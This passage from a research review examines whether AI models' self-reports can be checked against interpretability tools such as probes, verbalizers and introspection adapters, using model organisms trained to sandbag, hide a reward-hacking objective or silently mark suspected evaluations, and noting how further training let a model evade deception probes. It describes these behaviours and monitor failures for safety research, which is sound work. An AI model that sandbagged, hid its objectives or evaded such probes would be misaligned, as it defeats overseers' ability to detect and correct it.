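*Replication Data* (2026), a replication attempt, reports that the result didn't hold up after a correction for length or across models. It did find repetition and a narrowing vocabulary, but attributes both to long outputs in general. A model that writes "loop" while repeating itself may be right, but it could have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could, much as Gemini could infer its temperature from a sentence it had written.

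### Is an introspection adapter a probe that speaks?

Researchers can also train a model to give better reports, which makes the distinction between a report and a tool less clear. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

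The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. AuditBench contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to report. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best existing method that reads a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Another model had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours. Without the adapter, it reported two. It never reported that the behaviours were aimed at getting high scores.

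The blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language*, asked whether such an adapter is really just a probe. Both learn from labelled examples and depend on information in the model's activations. The blogger would trust the probe more because its reading doesn't pass through the model's speech, which is the part of the model's behaviour that training shapes most directly.

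The comparison is only partly right, because an adapter changes what the model computes and a probe doesn't. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, an adapter that only added one fixed vector at one layer made correct self-descriptions 2.4 times as common as with no adapter. Because the vector is the same for every model, it can't contain the information that distinguishes one model's behaviour from another's, so that information must come from the model. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter brings out an existing ability, but they don't claim that this ability is introspection in the strict sense.

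Training can also undermine a probe, even though the probe doesn't rely on what the model says. bigsnarfdude describes an experiment in which further training let a model temporarily evade existing deception probes, though newly trained probes worked again. Training new probes requires reliable labels, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not have.

The adapter's mistakes show how shared labels could produce false agreement. It often attributes behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. It described something like sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses for those models, compared with 15.8 percent for models with other hidden behaviours, so one such response only about doubles the odds of sandbagging. If a probe trained on the same fine-tuned models as the adapter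 also indicated sandbagging, it would be a mistake to double the odds again unless the adapter and the probe were known to raise false alarms on different models.

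## How accurate are the tools when the right answer is known?

Whether a self-report agrees with a tool means little unless we know the tool's error rates, which researchers can measure only on cases where they know the right answer independently. They have created such cases by training a model to mark its own suspicions, giving a model a secret objective, rerunning a model on edited prompts, and inserting a concept into a model's activations. None of these methods provides complete answers, so a tool can score badly because of gaps in the answers as well as its own errors.

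### A model that marks its suspicions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their verbalizer could detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't tell what Opus suspected in any one conversation, so they could only predict how groups of conversations should differ. Opus should suspect a test more often in real tests than in ordinary use, more often when researchers steer it towards the idea of being tested, and less often when a test looks more realistic. They ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the resulting descriptions presented the conversation as a test.

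The flags broadly followed all three predictions. The researchers flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and Opus never voiced a suspicion in 7 of those 10. They also flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, both about designing tests.

A tool that missed most suspicions could also pass these comparisons if it missed about as many in each group. In a scenario that gave Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the verbalizer flagged. Part of the reason is that the verbalizer described only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But its descriptions of tokens right next to the remark in which Opus voiced suspicion didn't mention suspicion either.

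To measure a tool's error rate, a researcher needs to know the right answer for each conversation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to supply that answer. The model adds the sign § to its response when it recognises an evaluation, and does not mention the evaluation in any other way.

Donnelly and colleagues had reasons not to use simpler labels. The source of a prompt doesn't show how the model interpreted it, since a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test models. Asking the model afterwards lets it reconsider the conversation, and its answer can differ from what it says unprompted. They cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time,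 up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

The training began with 164,470 documents, written by GPT-4.1, about a fictional company whose "X100" models put § in their answers whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. After training on these documents, Qwen followed the same rule, most reliably when its instructions said it was an X100 model. But it also reasoned at length about whether to add the §, so anyone reading that reasoning could see that it suspected an evaluation.

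To remove that reasoning, the researchers collected the model's answers to benchmark questions and to messages from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. They kept only the benchmark answers with the marker and the WildChat answers without it. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then cut every mention of evaluations and markers from the reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate 5,000 of these edited transcripts, and then to prefer an edited transcript to an unedited one in 31,644 pairs. In half of the pairs, the unedited transcript also used the marker incorrectly, either by including it in a WildChat answer or by omitting it from a benchmark answer.

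The table compares what the original Qwen wrote in its reasoning with how often the trained model used the marker. HarmBench contains plainly harmful requests, and Triggers contains harmful tasks with added hints of a test environment.

| | Original: "this looks like a test question" | Original: "this user is testing me" | Marker | Marker when told it is an evaluation | Marker when told it is not |
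|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU (multiple choice)** | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| **HarmBench** | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| **Triggers** | 8.0% | 27.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| **WildChat** | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Telling the model that nobody was evaluating it cut the marker's rate on MMLU from 99.7 to 0.1 percent, so the marker is clearly related to evaluation and is unlikely to be only a reflex to multiple-choice questions. But this doesn't prove that the marker reflects what the model believes. A model that has learned to mark evaluations might omit the marker because it was told there was no evaluation, whether or not it believed that.

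The marker also covers only one kind of recognition. Over 3,176 prompts, it correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test, and at −0.09 with its remarks that the user's purpose was to test it. On Triggers, the original model suspected the user's purpose 27 percent of the time, but the trained model used the marker in only 4.8 percent of answers. In simulated workplaces where it could do something harmful, the trained model almost never used the marker, even when told it was being evaluated. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing, especially in safety tests, where suspicion matters most. The training may be partly responsible, since the researchers kept only the benchmark answers that already had the marker.

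### How well the tools predicted the marker

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle. They built all of these tools on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the marker means. They then applied them to the trained model's activations before any marker appeared.

They scored each tool by its AUC, another name for the AUROC that Vicentino used for known and unknown names. Suppose two answers with the marker get probe scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an answer that has the marker with one that doesn't. The answer with the marker scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the probe's AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores,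 so it doesn't change with the cutoff between yes and no.

The tools did best at the position just before the model starts its reasoning. These are the results there for the best version of each:

| | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildChat** | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| **BBH (reasoning problems)** | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| **EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues)** | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
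| **Triggers** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| **Median** | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These modest medians are probably still too high. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the marker with an AUC of 0.97, higher than any of the tools scored here. Without BBH, the medians are 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle. The researchers also picked the best version of each tool on the same prompts they used to score it, which favours versions that did well by chance. The original Qwen, with no oracle training, had a best median of 0.58 across the same 18 ways of asking the question, so the oracle's training added little. Four probes came from prompts that state outright whether the model is being tested, and their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56.

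When a state is uncommon, a tool with an AUC of 0.82 can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. On WildChat, the marker appeared in about 15 percent of answers. If the lens's scores form bell curves of equal width for answers with and without the marker, a researcher could choose a threshold with a sensitivity and a specificity of 74 percent. Only a third of the flagged answers would then have the marker. The correction for a judge's known error rates could still recover the overall rate of 15 percent, but only if those error rates were accurate. The estimate would be 23 percent if the researcher's figure for specificity were five points too high, and 5 percent if it were five points too low.

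Some of the tools' errors may be due to the marker. A probe that correctly detected suspicion about a user's purpose would lose points whenever the marker was missing, and all three tools were near chance on Triggers, where the original model had that suspicion most often. The lens may also have done worse because it reads which words a model is disposed to say, and the researchers had just trained this model not to talk about evaluations. Any tool built on the original Qwen may also work less well on the retrained model.

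Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable yet. They consider their test fairly easy, since the model relied on conspicuous cues and the marker is a way of expressing recognition. Their conclusion seems right for tools used without further calibration. Their numbers come from one model and one training recipe, so they are weaker evidence of how often a probe would be wrong about Claude.

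### A model with a secret

Activation-reading tools have done better in tests where investigators have to find out what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one such test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. The model had learned from made-up documents that reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to hide why.

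The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original audit. It could question the model and, depending on the trial, use a natural language autoencoder, an SAE or a search of the model's training data. It succeeded if its final report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, but not if the report only listed a few odd habits.

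With the autoencoder, agents could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that reward models have biases.

Earlier agents had succeeded at this task with an SAE. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that this worked only when the SAE's training text included the made-up documents. This time, the researchers trained both tools on general text. The autoencoder still had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from those documents.

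The researchers also knew to read activations from just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of autoencoders trained at their usual depth, two thirds of the way through, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor studying an unfamiliar model might well have chosen that depth and missed the root cause.

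How much the autoencoder helped also depended on which training data the agent could search. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder added nothing. It did help agents that could search all the training data, which did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

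Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers graded 22 of them by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They also told it to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. That instruction covers SAE features too, so it doesn't explain why only the autoencoder helped.

In this audit the right answer is certain because the developers planted the objective, but it is a single answer about the whole model. An agent could read dozens of descriptions, find one that mentions the Oxford study, and succeed even if most of the others were false. The only model audited had a hidden objective, so we also can't tell how often the tool would suggest one in a model without any. The audit is good evidence that a verbalizer can suggest the right hypothesis, but it doesn't measure how often individual descriptions are false, which a researcher needs to know when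 using one to contradict a self-report.

### Rerunning the model on an edited prompt

In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE, an activation oracle and an autoencoder gave no benefit, though all three had helped in audits of this kind. The test took its reference answers from CHIVE, a system that looks for behaviour nobody planted. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour still occurs. It also writes an explanation, but the researchers graded the tools only on the measured effects of the edits. They didn't treat the explanations as correct, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

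These answers don't depend on any reading of activations, but they are subject to sampling error. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, a drop from 26 to 1, as in Gemma's coding mistake, is too large to be chance, but a change from 15 to 21 could easily be chance. The answers also cover only the edits somebody tried, and removing one of two sufficient causes, like *dreadful* in the film review, may change nothing.

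The agents that predicted the effects could query a tool up to five times per case. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two target models and with agents from three model families. They also tried to get the agents to use the tools better, both by hand and automatically. No version predicted the effects better than an agent that only read the transcript.

The agents sometimes used the tools' output. In the coding case, the autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent predict that renaming those two inputs would prevent the mistake. In other cases the output missed what mattered or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions mostly covered things the agent could already see in the transcript. They rarely stated a cause, so the agent had to guess it from thousands of tokens of output.

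This explanation also fits the success with the hidden objective, where the autoencoder supplied a fact that the transcript didn't contain. In CHIVE's cases, most of what it supplied was already in the transcript. If the explanation is right, a tool should help most with a self-report that leaves something out, and least with a model's claim about which part of a prompt made it act.

Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, caution that their result may not fully apply to the company's system cards, which often cite such tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, like a coding error or an odd choice in a short story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Investigators also tend to rely on unusually specific or surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average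 one. And a system card often claims only that a model believed something, for instance that getting around its permissions was legitimate.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim about how a model saw its action usually implies a prediction about its behavior. Learning that a model saw its action as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the action as illegitimate, and the tools failed to improve predictions of that kind. The timing of a reading also matters, because a description taken after a model has acted may reflect the memory of a deception rather than an intention to deceive. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as "suggestive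 evidence" until experiments confirm the claims.

### Planting the state

Editing a prompt shows what changes a model's behaviour, but not what was in its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey controlled the activations directly using a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations for a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought.

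Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something unusual, a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It was asked whether it noticed anything unusual, and not simply what it was thinking about, because a vector that pushes a model towards the word "love" would make it complete "I am thinking about" correctly even if it had registered nothing beforehand. Answering yes requires a further step from the concept to the judgement that something is out of place. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but doesn't claim to have found that representation.

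Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20 percent of the time, at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models tested reported one. A report of an injection was therefore strong evidence of one in this experiment, but 100 trials can't establish that false alarms are rare enough for other uses. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 100 trials. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate, most of its positive reports of a rare state would be wrong.

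Lindsey knew whether he had added a vector, but he was less certain what the vector meant. The one he called "all caps" was the difference between shouted and ordinary text, which might include capital letters, loudness, anger or emphasis. If it mostly carried anger, a model that reported anger would be right but be marked wrong. A researcher can score whether a model notices an injection with only a record of which trials had one, but scoring whether it names the right concept also requires a correct label, just as with an SAE feature. The distinction matters in practice because *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found that large open models could sense an anomaly without identifying its content.

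Injecting a thought also leaves most of the model's report unchecked. Opus described the injected thought as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey counts only Opus's detection of the thought and its identification of the concept as verified, and suspects that the question may have prompted the other details.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer, and the model said in its next turn that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, the model said the word was intentional. Its report evidently depended on something in those activations, but the second report was false because Lindsey had chosen the word both times. A report can therefore depend on an internal state, as Lindsey's conditions for introspection require, and still be false.

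A year of follow-up work has not settled how far these results show introspection. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the published experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much other explanations could account for. He also examined how correct answers relate to models' habit of denying, as AIs, that they have mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. He still considers the question open, because the models most likely to introspect belong to the leading companies and outsiders can't run injection experiments on them. Since he can explain similar results in open models without introspection, he argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

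That dispute is about what models can report about themselves, so it matters less for testing a tool. A researcher who has injected a vector can check whether a probe or a verbalizer detects it even if the model can't introspect at all. Probes passed a test of this kind in phi-4 and similar models, detecting interventions that the models themselves did not detect. But an injected vector is often much stronger than anything the model would produce itself, so a tool that finds it easily may still miss a faint suspicion that the model forms on its own.

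## Can a self-report show that a tool is wrong?

If a model reports a faint suspicion that a tool fails to detect, the report may be better evidence than the tool's negative result. How much better depends on how accurate the model's reports have been in cases that could be checked.

Gemma3-27B has a record of this kind. It noticed 39 percent of injected concepts and, with the standard prompt, never claimed to notice one that wasn't there. Suppose that its true false-alarm rate is 1 percent, that the state is present in 30 percent of cases, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, as in the worked example. If their errors are independent and only Gemma says yes:

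P(present) = (0.30 × 0.39 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.39 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.0234 / 0.0297 ≈ 0.79

In the worked example, where the report gave false alarms in 5 percent of cases, the same combination of a yes from the model and a no from the tool left a 53 percent chance that the state was present. Gemma's denials are much less reliable than its yes answers. When Gemma answers no and the tool detects the state, the state is still present 68 percent of the time, because Gemma misses so many injections. A researcher could sensibly accept Gemma's answer over the tool's when Gemma answers yes, but not when it answers no.

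A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts on a training method that yielded a 35-point gain when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only a 2-point gain on more general benchmark questions.

How the model learned to report on itself also matters. A model trained until it reproduced a tool's output exactly would repeat all of the tool's mistakes. It would never disagree with the tool, and its agreement would be no evidence that the tool was right. Even a model whose self-reports are usually accurate is sometimes wrong, so correcting the tool in a particular case requires another test that relies on neither the tool nor the self-report.

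### Describing its own features

The best-developed case concerns the labels on sparse autoencoder features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe such features. They took features of Llama-3.1-8B and the automatically written labels that Neuronpedia lists for them. They then put a feature's direction into a copy of Llama, in place of a word's starting vector, and asked the copy what the direction meant. They trained the copy to give the existing label.

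The copy describes what a direction stands for, so its reports don't cover what the model is processing at the moment. The copy has also been fine-tuned, so it is describing the original model rather than itself, which Li and colleagues concede is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

They tested the copy on 1,550 features it had not seen in training. The simulator score is the usual correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the description, here multiplied by 100.

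| Source of the description | Simulator score |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's labels | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned in two different ways | 45.1 and 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, its close predecessor | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained conversion between the two models' activations | 45.2 |

So the copies did slightly better than labels of the kind they had learned from.

### How a student can beat its teacher

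Suppose the training set contains 100 features with similar directions, all of which respond to phrases of contrast. Sixty of their labels mention contrast, and the other 40 are wrong, each in a different way. A model that can't memorise every label does best in training by giving "contrast" a probability of about 60 percent and dividing the rest among many other descriptions. If it is then asked for the most likely description of another such feature, it will answer "contrast" every time and always be right, even though only 60 percent of the training labels were. Similarly, a line fitted through scattered measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the measurements.

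This works only if the mistakes are scattered, because training of this kind will reinforce a consistent mistake. If 60 of the 100 labels for features that respond to the vocabulary of secrecy were "deception", the model would learn to answer "deception" every time, and would be wrong more often than the labels.

Some of Neuronpedia's labels are certainly careless. One feature responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its label mentions technical terms related to "computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. On a second measure in the study, in which GPT-4.1-mini compared each new description with the existing label, the model's description scored zero. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with that score. They attributed 43.5 percent of the zeros to poor labels, 18 percent to features so rarely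 active that they are hard to describe, 11 percent to errors by GPT-4.1-mini, and only about 27 percent to plain mistakes by the trained model.

These figures don't give an accuracy rate for either the labels or the model, because the researchers checked only the cases where the two disagreed. Where the model had copied a bad label, its report matched the label, so nobody checked it. The FDA warns against discrepant analysis because it has the same flaw.

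### Was the scorer on the student's side?

The simulator score doesn't have this problem, since it compares descriptions with real activations. But Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may predict best from text worded like a typical label, which is what a model trained on thousands of labels produces. An accurate label in unusual words could lose a point or two for its style, and the gain is only about two points. I expect some of the gain would remain with a neutral scorer, but we can't tell how much from the published score.

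Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, tried other scorers. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts a feature's direction *h* into something the model can read in place of a word:

*f*(*h*) = *αh* + *b*

For Llama-3.1-8B, the simplest version has 4,097 adjustable numbers: the scale *α* and the 4,096 entries of the vector *b*. A slightly larger version adds a limited adjustment for particular directions. Both are trained on features paired with existing labels.

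In generation scoring, a model writes short conversations that fit a description, and the researchers count how many activate the feature. In detection scoring, a model reads the description and judges which existing passages activate the feature. The F1 score combines the share of activating passages the model finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

| | Llama 3.3 70B, generation | Llama 3.3 70B, detection (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B, detection (F1) |
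|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing label** | 50.0% | 0.673 | 0.722 |
| **Existing label and five paraphrases** | 60.4% | 0.701 | 0.712 |
| **Best adapter** | 69.7% | 0.760 | 0.722 |

The large model's adapter beat the labels on both detection and generation, while the small model's adapter only tied with them on detection. On generation, the small model's best adapter beat the labels by 47.6 to 41.1 percent on the same set of features. Whether an adapter beats the labels it was trained on can therefore depend on which test is used.

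The gap between 50 and 70 percent also overstates the adapter's advantage. The adapter produced six descriptions of each feature, and the researchers kept the one that scored best in a first round, then scored it again. The existing label was the same text six times, so this selection could not improve its score. The paraphrases are a fairer comparison, though they probably vary less than six new descriptions do. So some of the improvement comes from testing descriptions against the feature's real activations, which a researcher could do with descriptions from any source.

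In generation scoring, the same Llama model wrote both the descriptions and the conversations, so it may have been better at following its own wording than the labeller's. A description that covers only part of what activates a feature can also still score 100 percent.

The vector *b* accounts for about 85 percent of the best adapter's improvement, measured by how well the model predicts the labels of features held out from training. Because *b* is the same for every feature, the information about a particular feature has to come from *h*. On its own, *b* makes the model produce generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of what the adapter learns is therefore what a label should look like.

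In individual cases, the test can still show that a self-report describes a feature better than its label does. One feature had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features shared. Only 2 percent of the conversations written to fit that label activated the feature. The adapter described it as event listeners and callback functions, code that waits for something to happen, and 98 to 100 percent of the conversations written to fit the adapter's descriptions activated the feature. Without the adapter, the same model had confidently described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth, and none of the conversations written to fit that description activated it. Pepper and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but among 4,541 features of the smaller model they found 30 for which every version of the label failed completely and one of the adapter's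 descriptions worked every time.

These results bear on the "deception" features that Berg and colleagues steered in Llama 3.3 70B, since Goodfire supplied those labels too. Running an adapter on the features would be an easy check, and two researchers, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, worked on both studies. If the adapter described the features as representing pretence as a topic, that wouldn't be enough to show which label is right, because the adapter learned from the same labeller. Researchers could test the two labels by measuring the features in conversations that discuss pretence without any lying, and in conversations where someone lies but pretence isn't discussed.

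### Does it help that the model is describing itself?

Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own workings better than another model can. On most of their measures, Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described them. It also learned faster, reaching 71 to 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure, with 0.8 percent of the training features, compared with 24 to 66 percent for Qwen.

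But Llama-3-8B and the 70B model were among the models that beat the existing labels, so a model doesn't need self-knowledge to correct a label. It seems to matter more whether the explainer represents things in a similar way to the target. The features were active in nearly the same places in Llama-3-8B as in the target, with a correlation of 94 percent, while for Qwen the correlation was close to zero. Giving the 70B model a pre-trained conversion improved its descriptions of SAE features by 14 percent. A model has an advantage with its own vectors partly because they need no conversion. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B explained the base model's features better than the base model did, scoring 57 percent on agreement with existing labels, compared with 43 percent for the base model.

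In another experiment, the same researchers had models predict how an answer would change if activations from one prompt were copied into another. Qwen predicted its own result exactly in 64.0 percent of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's in 54.1 percent. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the copied activation, it still predicted 59.9 percent exactly. More than half of Qwen's advantage over Llama therefore came from something other than reading the activation, perhaps just from information about how it tends to answer.

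Whether the describer has privileged access matters little in practice for correcting labels, as long as the descriptions pass the test, but it matters more for claims that nobody can test. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings such self-descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques".

### When the model voices what the tool missed

In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the natural language autoencoder detected it. Opus's remarks are unusually good evidence against the tool because Opus had not learned them from the tool and no question prompted them. The blackmail test was also the only one of 16 evaluations in which Opus voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, so it was the only one that gave Fraser-Taliente and colleagues many remarks to compare with the tool's output.

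Sampling explains part of this. Suppose that a remark takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response. Fifty tokens chosen at random have only about a 40 percent chance of including any of it:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If Opus was suspicious only around the time it said so, the tool would miss most such cases because it sampled tokens from other places. Reading every token, or choosing tokens around the remark, would fix that problem, but it would not have been enough here because the descriptions of tokens right beside the remarks missed the suspicion too. The program that graded the descriptions probably didn't cause the misses, since it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 examples.

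Even if Opus wrote about a test without really suspecting one, something in its activations must have led it to write those words, and the tool's descriptions left that out. The tool reads only one layer, and the information may have been clearer at another. The researchers conclude that the tool apparently underestimated Opus's awareness here, and they recommend using it to compare evaluations rather than to measure how strongly a model believes it is being evaluated.

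The remarks can show only what the tool missed. They can't show that the tool was wrong to find suspicion in transcripts where Opus said nothing, because Opus didn't deny being suspicious.

### Asking afterwards

Models seldom volunteer that they suspect they are being evaluated, but they can be asked. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures in which Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations when asked afterwards but mentioned only 2.3 percent unprompted. This difference does not by itself show that Opus kept suspicions to itself, or that a tool that found less suspicion must have missed some.

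However, Opus may have inferred the later answer only when asked. The question raises a possibility that Opus may not have considered, and Opus can then search the whole conversation for clues it had never put together. Similarly, a shopper who is asked on the way out whether the store played music to slow people down might think about it and say yes, without having noticed anything while inside.

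An earlier study by the institute shows that a model can answer such questions without any memory of the events. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) loaded a finished transcript into a model's context and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The transcripts of real coding work all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but other Claude models also answered questions about them. Those other models could not have been recalling an earlier suspicion, because they had not produced the transcripts.

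In the same study, the models called real coding sessions evaluations about as often as they did simulated sessions with the same kinds of tasks. So unless researchers know how often Opus 4.6 answers yes about genuine use, they can't rule out that much of the 45.5 percent reflects general wariness.

A later answer could still draw on an earlier suspicion, since attention lets a model use activations from earlier positions. Researchers could test this by removing the signs of suspicion from those activations, leaving the text unchanged, and asking again. If the answer stayed the same, it probably came from rereading the text. Until someone runs this test, a model later saying it was suspicious is weak evidence that a tool missed something. If the model says it wasn't suspicious, that is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the model being honest.

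### Training a model to predict itself

Questions about what would change a model's behaviour are easier to check, because researchers can make the change and observe the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on such questions using CHIVE, their system for testing edited prompts. The model sees its own transcript and a claim about the effect of one edit, and answers yes or no. For example, the claim might be that renaming *max* and *min* would change the model's description of some code. The researchers get the correct answer by rerunning the model with the edit, so the training doesn't teach it to repeat an interpretability tool's output.

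They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations that Claude Opus had run, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself. Both improved substantially in settings the training had not covered. In one, a user asked whether somebody in a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. In another, a multiple-choice question came with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The models had to say whether their answer would change without the hint. They also improved on new CHIVE cases, including transcripts from an automated tool that provokes models into misbehaving. The larger model can't have improved by copying a stronger one, since it had produced its own training data.

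On the new CHIVE cases, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. But the test left out borderline cases. A claim counted as true only if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if the change was 15 points or less.

Teaching the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The larger model improved from 59 to 68 percent at naming a hint as the reason for its answer, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A model that does well on yes-or-no questions may therefore still explain itself poorly.

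Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access either. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found a large difference in a similar experiment with hints, where Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4 percent of the time and Llama's predictions about Qwen 58.1 percent of the time. One possible reason is that the models in Li and colleagues' experiment had to predict the new answer without seeing the original one, while in the CHIVE experiment every model could read the transcript. Without the original answer, Qwen could still predict itself by working out its own answer to the question, but Llama had to guess what Qwen would say.

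Suppose a trained model says that a phrase in the prompt made no difference, but a tool's output suggests that it did. The model at least has a track record on questions of that kind, and a researcher can also check by deleting the phrase. Karvonen and colleagues point out that there may be no clean edit to make when the question is about a suspicion the model never voiced. The researcher would then have to assume that the track record carries over to such questions.

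## Does combining several methods settle the matter?

If a model denies a suspicion it never voiced, researchers may not be able to test the denial by editing the prompt. They can still check it against the results of several tools, which social scientists call triangulation. Suppose three tools each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 0.8 percent of cases, and a majority vote is right in about 90 percent. If they always err on the same cases, all three are wrong in 20 percent, and the second and third tools add nothing.

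### Three measures, seven unknowns

A self-report and one tool yield three independent totals, too few to estimate the five unknowns: how common the state is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. A third measure raises the number of unknowns to seven, but it also provides enough totals to estimate them. Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns of answers, and seven of the eight totals are independent because all eight must add up to the number of cases. Statisticians call this calculation latent class estimation because nobody observes which class (state present or state absent) a case belongs to.

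The calculation assumes that the three measures err independently within each class. Any association between two measures must then come from the state itself. Let *p* be the share of cases with the state, and let *J* be a measure's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect measure. The association between measures 1 and 2 is:

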